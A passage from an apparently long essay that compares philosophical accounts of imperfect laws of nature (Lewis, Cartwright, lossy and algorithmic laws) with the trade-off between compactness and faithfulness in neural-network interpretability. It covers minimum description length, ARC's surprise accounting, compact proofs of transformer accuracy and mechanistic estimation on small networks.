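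and the head's output is a mixture of information from all the tokens in these proportions. A perfect copier would give the name a weight of 1 and everything else 0. But e^s is always greater than zero, so every other token gets some weight, and the ideal is as unattainable as a frictionless pivot. Suppose the head can read 15 tokens and the name's score is 5 higher than each of the others. The name then gets a weight of about 0.91, and the remaining 0.09 is contamination. With a lead of 10, the weight is above 0.999. A researcher can therefore say when "it copies the name" will be a good approximation, and can improve it by including the next most heavily weighted tokens. The head may also distort the information it passes on, which would need a further correction.

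A whole circuit has something in common with both the aspirin rule and the pendulum law. Like the aspirin rule, the claim that it prefers the same name as the network is right on some prompts and wrong on others. The claim that it produces the same probabilities is practically never exactly right, like the pendulum law. A researcher can gradually improve the circuit by adding heads. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found large discrepancies on ordinary prompts, and a researcher with only the circuit's average score could not have predicted which ones.

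The classification can also change as people learn more. Nainani and colleagues traced one failure of the indirect-object circuit to the test's ablation, which hid every repetition except "John" from the circuit. Anyone who knows this can expect the circuit to differ from the network when "Mary" is also repeated. This case supports Kowalenko's warning against assuming that a hedge can never be completed merely because nobody has completed it yet.

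### Algorithms instead of statements

Wheeler accepts Braddon-Mitchell's idea of lossy laws but thinks it makes no sense within Lewis's account. Lewis's laws are statements, and only an algorithm, a set of instructions for reproducing the data, can compress data. Wheeler defends the algorithmic theory, on which the laws of nature are the algorithms in the shortest possible description of all the data about the universe.

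Suppose a string of 30 digits alternates between 0 and 1, except that the seventh digit is wrong. The instruction "print 01 fifteen times" is much shorter than the string and gets 29 digits right. The remaining error is a compression artefact, a difference between the original and the algorithm's output, such as the blocky patches in a heavily compressed photograph. Wheeler sees an ideal law's errors as artefacts of this kind. A physicist who uses the pendulum law to work out g from a real pendulum should expect a slightly wrong value, because the law leaves out friction and the size of the weight.

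The philosopher James McAllister objects to the algorithmic theory of laws on the grounds that raw scientific data hardly ever compress. For example, Balmer's 1884 formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen matched the data available to him to within one part in 40,000, but did not reproduce them exactly. Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, replies that scientists often settle for lossy compression and choose the amount of loss to suit their purposes. However, while lossless compression has a definite shortest description in a given language, the shortest algorithm for lossy compression depends on how much error one tolerates, so "the best compression" is undefined until someone sets that level.

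Replacing statements with algorithms also may not make much difference. One can turn any algorithm into the statement that its output matches the data, which is false if the algorithm makes a single mistake. One can also turn "all Fs are Gs" into an instruction to predict G whenever there is an F. Demarest and Wilhelm (2026), in *Three Ontological Options for the Laws of the Best System*, point out that it is unclear what sort of object a best-system law is. The practical advantage of algorithms is that people judge them by how closely their output matches the data and don't expect them to be true.

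This is the more natural view of circuits. It is false that the 26 heads reproduce GPT-2 small's output on Wang and colleagues' sentences, since the circuit's average logit difference falls short of the network's. But a researcher can also run the circuit and use the shortfall to measure its loss. The same goes for the three-step algorithm, although it gives no output when both names are repeated, which is worse than giving an inaccurate one.

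### Cartwright on false laws

Nancy Cartwright's essay *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, in her 1983 book *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, argues that the fundamental laws of physics are false if read as descriptions of what happens. This is a stronger claim than that the laws have a few exceptions. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as Gmm′/r², but that isn't the total force if the bodies also carry electric charge. In an atom, the electric attraction between an electron and a proton is about 10^39 times as strong as the gravitational one, so the law of gravitation is not even approximately right about the total.

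One can make the law true by adding "if no forces other than gravity are at work". Cartwright accepts the amended law but finds it of little use, because it no longer applies to the complicated cases that people want to explain. Physicists explain those cases by assuming that gravity contributes the same amount whether or not other forces are present. She concludes that truth trades off against explanatory power. In another essay, *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, she treats describing nature and explaining it as two separate functions of a theory.

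One defence of the law of gravitation is that it describes only the part of the force due to gravity, and that the parts add up. Cartwright rejects this, arguing that only the total force actually occurs and that physicists add the parts only as a calculation. Whatever the merits of her argument in physics, it does not carry over to transformers. A transformer does add the outputs of its attention heads to the residual stream, and a researcher can read each contribution separately. When a name-mover head raises the score for "Mary" and a negative name mover lowers it, both contributions exist as lists of numbers in the computer. The claim that the first head raises the score for "Mary" can therefore be literally true on a prompt where the network ends up scoring "John" higher.

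She also argues that even if each cause has its own law, there is often no general law for how causes interact. This applies to transformers too. Later heads and MLPs respond to the sum of what came before, so removing one head can change what the others do. For example, the backup name movers take over when a researcher ablates the usual ones. Nobody could have predicted this from each head's contribution on an ordinary run.

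The backup heads also show why counting exceptions can mislead. Kowalenko's example is the claim that sea turtles have long lives, other things being equal. On average, predators eat 31% of green turtle hatchlings within the first hour, and most sea turtles die very young. If the best system is the one that gets the most facts right, it would include "sea turtles have short lives" instead, which is just as simple and fits far more cases. Kowalenko raises this as an objection to both Schrenk and Braddon-Mitchell, because biologists accept the hedged claim based on what happens when predators are absent. Similarly, "these heads copy the name to the output" is false of the backup heads on almost every ordinary run but true when the name movers are ablated. A lossy system scored only on ordinary runs would leave it out. A researcher can avoid this by including ablated runs among the facts the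 system must cover, or by stating the condition as part of the rule.

### When the list replaces the rule

GPT-2 small also failed to name the other person on 19 prompts without the keys. One could list these prompts as exceptions, as Schrenk lists tigers, or leave the rule as it is and accept the errors, as Braddon-Mitchell would. A third option is a probabilistic rule: on sentences of this form without the keys, the network names the other person 92.5% of the time. Schrenk notes that a probabilistic law is simpler than a list of exceptions but less informative, because it doesn't specify where the failures are.

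A larger test would help to decide. If someone ran 3,000 prompts instead of 300 and the failure rates stayed the same, the list would grow from 19 entries to about 190, and the first 19 would not have helped to predict the others. The clause about the keys would stay the same length, and it would have predicted most of the new failures on sentences with keys. A list that grows in step with the data is a record of the test, not part of a rule about the network, so it would be better here to drop the list and keep the rule, either accepting its errors or saying that it holds with a 92.5% chance.

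A rule can have so many exceptions that it no longer counts as a rule, but no fixed percentage marks that point. A rule that is right half the time is worthless if the network can only choose between two names, because the opposite rule does equally well, but it is very informative if the network can choose any of 50,257 tokens. The rule's value depends on how much better it does than the alternatives, including having no rule and recording each answer. One way to compare them is to count the bits needed to record each exception.

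The success rate also has to hold when the prompts change. GPT-2 small was nearly perfect on Wang and colleagues' original sentences, but its success rate fell when a remark repeating the other name was inserted. If every new kind of sentence brings its own exceptions, a high success rate mostly reflects which sentences the researchers chose.

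## Can compactness and faithfulness be counted in the same unit?

Researchers usually report a circuit's faithfulness as a percentage and its size as a number of heads or connections. Anyone choosing between a smaller circuit and a more faithful one then has to decide how many heads a percentage point is worth. Minimum description length, a method from information theory that Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, avoids that decision by measuring both in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. It adds the number of bits needed to state a rule to the number needed to correct the rule's errors.

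### The shortest message

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* starts from the idea that any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible. The regularity can be purely statistical. If a string of 10,000 zeros and ones comes from fair coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. But if the string has four times as many zeros as ones, in random order, a good code shortens it to about 7,200 bits.

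The best rule H for some data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the rule and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data once the rule is known. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, present the sum as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have a list of inputs, and Alice wants to tell Bob the output for each. She sends a rule, followed by whatever Bob needs to correct its mistakes.

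Suppose there are 1,000 outputs, each of them yes or no. A table of all the outputs takes 1,000 bits. Alice also has a 60-bit rule that is wrong about 50 outputs. There are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 outputs from 1,000, so it takes about 282 bits to say which 50 are wrong, and the total is 342. A more detailed rule takes 200 bits and is wrong about only 10 outputs. Listing those takes 78 bits, for a total of 278. (This ignores the few bits that say how many exceptions there are.)

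Alice has to correct every mistake, so the longer rule saves her 64 bits. Someone who accepts any rule that is right at least 95% of the time counts only the rule's own bits, and would choose the 60-bit one. A rule that is wrong half the time is useless to Alice, because listing 500 exceptions takes about 995 bits. The total is the same whether she writes the exceptions into the rule, as Schrenk would, or sends them afterwards as errors.

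The same calculation applies to GPT-2 small's trouble with "the keys". The rule "it names the other person" was wrong on 61 of 300 prompts, and listing those errors takes about 214 bits. Adding an exception for the keys leaves 22 errors, which take about 110 bits to list. The exception is therefore worth including if it takes fewer than about 104 bits to state.

Many explanations give probabilities instead of definite answers. Recording an output to which the explanation gave probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so confident mistakes take many bits to record. This turns the faithfulness score into bits. In the earlier example, where a circuit gave "Mary" a probability of 0.8 instead of the network's 0.9, recording tokens drawn from the network takes on average 0.053 bits more per token with the circuit's probabilities than with the network's own. With everything ablated, the excess is 0.53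 bits. Over 1,000 tokens, the circuit saves about 480 bits compared with full ablation, so it is worth stating if describing it takes fewer than 480 bits.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, has developed a similar method for judging explanations of a network's internal workings. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a 2024 post by the researcher Jacob Hilton, gives the formula

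total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one head from a fair coin carries 1 bit and ten in a row carry 10. The first term counts how often the explanation depends on something that could just as easily have been different. The second measures how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation.

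ARC estimates these probabilities by assuming that there is no structure until someone points some out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that answer. Unlike a proof, this kind of argument remains open to revision.

Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has two halves that receive the same eight inputs. In each half, seven AND or OR gates reduce them to one signal, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final OR gate combines the two signals. The gates look randomly arranged, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

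With no explanation, each output could equally well have been FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

A simple explanation is that the last gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four, so each output now carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. All 256 carry 106.25 bits, and the total is 107.25.

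The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Where the eight inputs enter, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. Further along, either both wires have one or neither does. This pattern takes 15 bits to describe, because there are 15 pairs and each could have gone the other way. It makes the two halves tend to disagree. Their signals have a correlation of −1 at the inputs, which halves at each layer because the explanation doesn't yet include any pattern in the AND and OR gates. At the final gate the correlation is −0.125. The chance that both signals are FALSE there drops from 25% to about 21.9%, so the chance of TRUE rises to 78.125%. The remaining surprise is 91.17 bits. Adding the 16 bits of explanation so far gives a total of 107.17, only 0.08 less than before the 15 bits were added.

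The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Describing this pattern takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

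Hilton knew a better explanation was unlikely because he had built the circuit himself. He chose the top half at random, made the bottom half its negation and joined them with an OR gate. A circuit with all its gates chosen at random would match this pattern about once in 2^23 (8.4 million) tries.

Surprise accounting also provides a test for whether a lookup table, which lists an output for each input, is a good enough explanation. According to ARC, it is if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. For Hilton's circuit, a table of 256 TRUEs is a bad explanation because another has a total surprise of only 23 bits. If a network has memorised the capitals of countries, there may be no better explanation of its answers than a table of countries and capitals, since nothing about the word "France" implies "Paris". This fits Lillicrap and Kording's expectation that much of what a network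 learns will not compress.

But it is hard to know that nothing better exists. Grünwald notes that no computer program can find the shortest description of every data set. A researcher who settles for a table may have missed the pattern. In Hilton's example, someone who looked only for small improvements might have stopped at the NOT gates, just before the step that removed nearly all the surprise.

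### Why does this circuit output TRUE?

Surprise accounting closely resembles minimum description length, but Hilton distinguishes them by purpose. Description length is used to choose a model for a set of data, while surprise accounting is used to explain why a given circuit behaves as it does. If the data are the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, the best model is a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, or "x₁ or not x₁" if it has to consist of gates. Either one describes the outputs perfectly in very few bits, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit, with its two halves and 15 AND or OR gates, outputs TRUE.

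Description length and surprise accounting also give different results for a full copy of the circuit. The circuit has 15 gates and 30 wires leading into them, each wire with or without a NOT gate. At one bit per gate and one per wire, the copy takes 45 bits and is enough to calculate every output. Its description length is therefore much better than the 107 bits of Hilton's intermediate explanations. Surprise accounting, however, takes the circuit as given. Running it on every input shows only that the output is TRUE all 256 times, not why, so the total is again 256 bits. This matches the intuition that a copy of the weights explains nothing.

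The two methods come closer together if the data include the signals inside the circuit. "Always TRUE" then leaves much of the data undescribed. The pattern Hilton found now helps, because the top half determines the bottom half and the final gate is always an OR. It shortens the copy from 45 bits to 22, plus whatever it takes to state the pattern. The reduction is 23 bits, the same number that Hilton's explanation takes.

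### Three measures of simplicity

Simplicity can be measured in other ways besides bits. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists three measures. Parsimony is the number of things the explanation mentions. Conciseness is its description length in bits, given what the reader already knows. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation.

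These measures can rank explanations differently. Suppose one explanation of a behaviour in GPT-2 small involves a single MLP and another involves ten attention heads. The first is more parsimonious, but an MLP in that network has about 4.7 million weights and ten heads have about 2 million, so the second is shorter if the explanation has to include the weights. Kolmogorov complexity and conciseness also differ for the digits of π. A million digits look random and take about 3.3 million bits in an ordinary code, but a short program can calculate them.

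The difference has mattered in practice for sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as combinations of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Researchers often measure simplicity by counting the entries in each description. A larger dictionary can reduce that number, but naming each entry then takes more bits. Naming eight entries from a dictionary of 1,000 takes about 80 bits, while naming five from a dictionary of a million takes about 100. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching to description length gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

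They also use simplicity to define what the physicist David Deutsch calls a hard-to-vary explanation. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. One could replace Demeter with another goddess without changing the predictions. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, has no such spare parts. The tilt also implies that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere, which the myth gets wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation E by

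hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of this score, meaning that no small edit to it would raise the score.

If the logarithm is to base 2 and k is in bits, the score is the negative of the total description length. The two rules for 1,000 outputs would score −342 and −278. Both could still be hard to vary if every small edit lowers the score and turning one rule into the other takes a complete rewrite. The test is good at exposing details that add length but no accuracy, such as a named goddess. It doesn't show that an explanation is the best available, and its result depends on the choice of k. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question.

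### A limit on error instead of a price

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, measure both compactness and faithfulness in bits. They want an explanation to be compositional, meaning that people can understand each part separately and work out what the whole does from the parts and their connections. They start with the usual sum of the bits needed to state the explanation and the bits needed to correct it until it matches the network. They then replace this sum with a constrained optimisation problem, in which the user sets a minimum level of faithfulness and the best explanation is the least complex one that reaches it.

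Their reason is that a network differs from ordinary data. Scientific measurements contain noise, and a rule that fits every point has usually fitted the noise too. Adding the bits needed for the rule to the bits needed for its errors guards against this. But anyone with the weights can calculate exactly what a network does, so there is no noise to guard against. This is a fair point, and it suggests another reason to doubt the sum. Alice can treat a bit of rule and a bit of error as equal because each adds one bit to the message she is sending. A researcher who wants to understand a network can already run it and doesn't need to send its outputs to anyone.

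The drawback of this approach is that the user has to choose the threshold. In the example with 1,000 outputs, raising the minimum accuracy from 95% to 96% changes the selected rule from the 60-bit one to the 200-bit one.

The framework does rule out some explanations that match only the outputs. It requires an explanation to contain enough detail to reconstruct what each part does, within some tolerance. "Always TRUE" would fail that test for Hilton's circuit.

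Gauderis and colleagues separate the complexity of describing the parts and their wiring, which they consider objective, from the complexity of relating the parts to human concepts, which depends on the person. They illustrate the first with a small network that takes 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each element (a box or wire) in a diagram of the network. Drawn as a single box, the network has 256 weights and 3 elements, or 2,096 bits. A diagram with separate parts for animal and colour, in which the colour part still receives some of the animal part's results, has 208 weights and 10 elements, or 1,824 bits. Removing that unnecessary connection leaves 200 weights and 9 elements, or 1,744 bits.

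The values of 8 and 16 bits are arbitrary, as Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge, but the result doesn't depend on them much, which makes this a kind case in Lewis's sense. The third diagram beats the second whatever values are used, since it has fewer weights and fewer elements. It also beats the single box unless each element is counted as about 75 bits or more.

The effort people need to understand an explanation is harder to count in bits. The last step saves 80 bits, so it improves the explanation only if the new parts are at most 80 bits harder to relate to familiar concepts, and nobody knows how to measure that. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives short descriptions to structures people tend to find clear, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. Compressing the network would then also make it easier to understand. But someone still has to judge what people find clear, and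 that judgement becomes part of the code.

### How many bits does a rule take?

Measuring both the rule and its error in bits sets the exchange rate Lewis left open, at one bit of rule for one bit of error, but it does not determine how many bits the rule or the error amounts to.

The problem is mostly in measuring the rule itself. Grünwald says that once a rule gives probabilities, there is only one reasonable way to measure its errors. But the rule's length can be very large in one code and small in another, so the method is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". Shaw and colleagues make the same point in terms of probability. Encoding a rule in 60 bits is equivalent to giving it a prior probability of 2^−60, and one can choose any prior over a neural network's weights.

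The exception for the keys was worth including if it took fewer than 104 bits. The test prompts used eight objects, so a code designed for those prompts can pick out the keys in 3 bits. In English at 8 bits per character, "except when the object is the keys" takes 272 bits. The best rule therefore includes the exception only under the first code.

The number of bits needed to describe a circuit varies even more. Specifying which 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads are in Wang and colleagues' circuit takes about 95 bits if the reader already has the model. A reader without it also needs the weights of those heads, which take another 164 million bits.

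With enough data, the choice of programming language stops mattering, because the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, however long the data are. Shaw and colleagues prove that codes with a similar guarantee exist for transformers, by showing that a transformer can imitate a general-purpose computer and giving its weights the length of the program they carry out. But the constant can be large, because it has to cover a translator from one language to the other. That could easily take thousands of bits, while the two rules for 1,000 outputs were only 64 bits apart. Shaw and colleagues also say that their guarantees are not enough to ensure good results with real models and data. They built a practical version that favoured a compact, hand-made solution to a test problem, but ordinary training from a random start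 failed to find such a solution.

### The reference class

Surprise accounting has its own version of this problem. To count an OR gate as 1 bit, Hilton had to compare his circuit with a reference class, a set of imagined circuits in which every such gate is equally likely to be AND or OR and every wire is as likely to have a NOT gate as not.

If 90% of the gates in the reference class were OR gates, it would be more surprising to find an AND in one half opposite every OR in the other, and the full explanation would take about 32 bits instead of 23. If every circuit in the class consisted of a random half joined by an OR gate to its own negation, the pattern would add no bits. Hilton built the circuit this way, so the pattern would not surprise someone who knew his method.

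The ranking of Hilton's explanations depends partly on the reference class. The 23-bit explanation beats the 107-bit ones by so much that modest changes to the class make no difference, but almost any change could erase the 0.08 bits gained from the NOT gates. Hilton has acknowledged that the choice of class is arbitrary, that this is an obstacle to a formal theory, and that ARC has not resolved it.

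Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) encountered a more general form of the difficulty in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. They were looking for a method that estimates a quantity from whatever arguments someone supplies, without making errors it could have predicted. Suppose the quantity is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. With no further information, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proofs of all twenty digits bring it to the correct value, 78.

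One way to make this precise is to require that the errors average out to zero over some range of problems. Someone then has to choose the range and decide how likely each problem is. Christiano and colleagues called this choice "seemingly arbitrary" and considered it perhaps the greatest limitation of the approach. They wanted a method that avoids the choice but had no satisfactory proposal.

### How many outputs count?

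Even with an agreed code and reference class, the winner depends on how many outputs the researcher wants the explanation to cover. Here are the totals in bits for the two rules from the first example if their error rates stay the same:

| Number of outputs | Full table | 60-bit rule, 5% wrong | 200-bit rule, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 86 | 207 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 342 | 278 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,918 | 1,003 |

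The short rule is better for 100 outputs, where the longer one is worse than no rule at all. The longer rule becomes better somewhere between 600 and 700 outputs. A rule's description stays the same length however often the rule is used, but the corrections for its errors keep adding up, so the more accurate rule is always better given enough data.

The same arithmetic applies to a copy of GPT-2 small's weights, which takes about 4 billion bits. If a 200-bit rule gets about 1% of yes-or-no outputs wrong and its errors follow no pattern, correcting them takes about 0.08 bits per output. The copy would then be the shorter description after about 50 billion outputs.

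## What does the trade-off look like in models small enough to analyse?

Most of the numbers used so far to weigh a rule's length against its errors came from invented examples. A few researchers have measured the trade-off in small, real networks trained on simple tasks with known answers.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head, no MLPs and about 8,300 weights. They differed only in the random seed used for training, and on average they were right on 99.92% of inputs.

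All 151 work in much the same way. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. For instance, if the numbers are 12, 30, 52 and 53, then 53 gets about 77% of the attention and 52 gets nearly all the rest, so the output is normally 53.

Researchers would usually test this explanation by ablation. Gross and colleagues instead used it to prove a lower bound on a transformer's accuracy. Each proof starts with a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overestimates a transformer's accuracy, whatever its weights. The researchers then run that calculation on one particular transformer. The calculation is by far the longer part, so they measured a proof's length by counting its arithmetic operations.

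The longest proof runs the transformer on all 16.8 million possible inputs and counts the right answers. It gives the exact accuracy and needs no explanation of how the network works. The shortest proof is that accuracy can't be below 0%, which is true of every network. An explanation makes the proofs in between possible by showing which cases we can skip.

For example, the head's output is a weighted average of information about the four numbers. Gross and colleagues used this to show that if the transformer is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the inputs that combine them. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of the fourth power, so they call this the cubic proof. Even shorter proofs treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume that the head copies whichever of them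 would do the most harm.

The team wrote 102 proof strategies: the full check, the cubic proof and 100 shorter ones. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 transformers:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic proof | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| A shorter proof | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
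| The shorter proof without an averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column counts the numbers still needed to describe the transformer's behaviour, assuming the proof is right about its structure. The full check uses no structure, so it leaves 64 scores to fill in for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The shorter proofs generally left fewer numbers unexplained, which suggests that shortening a proof requires understanding the model. Consistent with this, Gross and colleagues could not find a way to handle the copying step with little computation, apparently because they did not know how the weights carry it out.

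The trade-off is very uneven. Replacing the full check with the cubic proof cuts the length by a factor of about 4 million and lowers proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. Moving to the shorter proof cuts the length by a further factor of 16 but lowers proved accuracy by another 25 points. Among the first three proofs in the table, the cubic one is the best choice for anyone who would give up between 0.2 and 6.3 percentage points of proved accuracy to halve a proof's length. This range is wide, so this is a kind case in Lewis's sense, at least if one measures simplicity by the logarithm of a proof's length.

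### More faithful explanations give tighter bounds

To shorten their proofs, Gross and colleagues simplified the transformer's computation. For example, they replaced a 64-by-64 table of how strongly each possible last number attends to each other number with a table in which, in effect, only the size of the number attended to matters. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest one in the real table, but the weaker patterns are not zero, so the simplified table is close to what the transformer computes but not identical.

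Some of the 151 transformers fitted the simplification better than others, so the team could compare different levels of faithfulness while holding the length of the proof fixed. The bound was tighter when the main pattern was more dominant. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, an increase from 500 to 700 in the ratio between the two strongest patterns was associated with proving about four percentage points more of the true accuracy. The ratio accounted for only 41% of the variation in the bound.

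Understanding a transformer helps a researcher shorten a proof about it by showing which details hardly matter and can be left out. But short proofs give weak bounds, because the omitted details still have some effect on the transformer, and a proof has to allow for the worst effect they could have.

A bound can also be weak because the proof makes poor use of the explanation. The averaging trick in the table doubled the accuracy that could be proved while adding almost nothing to the proof's length. Suppose an answer depends on the sum of two terms, y and −y plus or minus at most 0.1, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum never falls below −0.1. But a proof that takes the worst case of each term separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, and gets −10.1. The trick moves the part that depends only on y from the second term into the first before taking the worst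 cases, which gives −0.1 again. This improves the proof without changing the explanation of how the head works, so the bound reflects both the explanation and how well the proof uses it.

### How small errors add up

The most serious obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The table of attention scores is the product of four smaller matrices, and simplifying the finished table introduced only a small error. They tried to save more work by simplifying the matrices before multiplying them, but the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof could no longer guarantee any useful accuracy.

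A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Multiplying the four matrices takes three steps, and at each step every entry of the result is a sum of 32 products. Suppose the parts left out of the explanation are all random 1s and −1s. Most of the products then cancel, so a typical entry grows by a factor of about √32, or 5.7, at each step and about 180 over all three. But unless the cancellation is proved, a worst-case proof has to allow for a factor of 32 at each step, or about 33,000 in all.

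A short explanation of a network can be nearly right and still not support a useful proof. A worst-case proof can't assume that the parts left out of the explanation are just noise, even if they are. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors from these parts don't build up. They suggest asking what these parts typically do instead of the worst they could do.

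Their evidence comes from one very simple task and single-layer transformers, although they also checked the method on 604 transformers for lists of other lengths. They acknowledge that the proofs led to no new kind of insight into the transformers. Researchers have since used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that perform group operations, which a later section discusses.

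### Estimates instead of guarantees

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, had already tried the more relaxed approach on a network that finds the largest of several numbers. Wu aimed for a reasonable estimate of the probability the network gives to the right answer, not a guaranteed minimum. ARC, the group behind surprise accounting, now calls this kind of performance estimate "mechanistic", meaning that it is deduced from the network's structure rather than from a sample of its outputs.

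The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimates with a case like this. A network takes ten yes-or-no inputs, so there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a crude argument from its structure suggests an average output of 0. When tested on 100 combinations, it outputs 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, assuming the other 924 are similar. A mechanistic estimate would still count those 924 as 0, giving 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nothing in the argument so far links them to the tested combinations. Raising that estimate to 1 would require a reason why the output is always 1.

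ARC judges an explanation by whether it saves computation compared with running the network, and does not require that people be able to read it. The explanation can be as long as the network's weights and just as hard to follow, provided an algorithm can use it to make good estimates. This gives up much of the reason for wanting a compact explanation.

ARC judges explanations against random sampling. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, running it on 10,000 random inputs typically gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. In its matching sampling principle, ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method, given a suitable explanation of the network, can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation. An explanation could meet this standard by simply stating the network's accuracy, so ARC requires the same explanation to yield good estimates for a range of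 randomly chosen questions about the network.

The evidence for the principle comes mostly from untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of their method had a mean squared error roughly 10 to 100 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, some versions did worse than sampling. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. Training gives the weights a structure that the method does not take into account.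 In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

ARC also has no formal definition of "mechanistic". It hoped to replace the word with a purely mathematical test, based on a stronger conjecture that some mechanistic method always beats sampling by a certain margin. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires a mechanistic method to do as well as sampling. The test was also weak because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random, often beat sampling by the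 same margin without explaining anything. An accurate estimate is therefore not enough to show that someone has an explanation.

### Ten weights and 40 bits

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a few neurons after each. If h holds the neurons' current values and x is the next number, the new values are

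ReLU(Ah + bx)

where A and b are weights and ReLU turns negative values into zero. After the last number, a third set of weights converts h into a score for each position, and the highest score is the network's answer.

The smallest network ARC analysed has two neurons and ten weights, and it reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The second-largest number is then just the smaller one. The network's answer depends on the difference between its two scores, which always has the form

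a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

with a₀ and a₁ positive. This difference should be positive when x₀ is the larger number and negative when x₁ is. The values of a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions of the plane the inputs fall in. In four regions, it is enough to check which of the two is larger to see that the answer is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore changes its answer very near the line x₀ = x₁, but not exactly on it, and it is wrong about the inputs in the thin wedge between. The wedge contains about 1 in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to detect errors this rare.

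ARC also counted the bits of surprise in this explanation. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits. Comparing a₀ with a₁ in four regions takes 4 more, and finding them nearly equal in each of the other two takes 11. The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains about the accuracy.

By ARC's standard, someone fully understands a network when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Picking the best of 1,024 random candidates, for example, is 10 bits of optimisation. ARC thinks 40 bits of surprise plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. This is a judgement, because ARC has no separate count of the bits that training used. The only firm limit it mentions is the size of the weights, which would be 320 bits for ten weights at 32 bits each. That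 limit is too loose to show whether 40 bits meets the standard.

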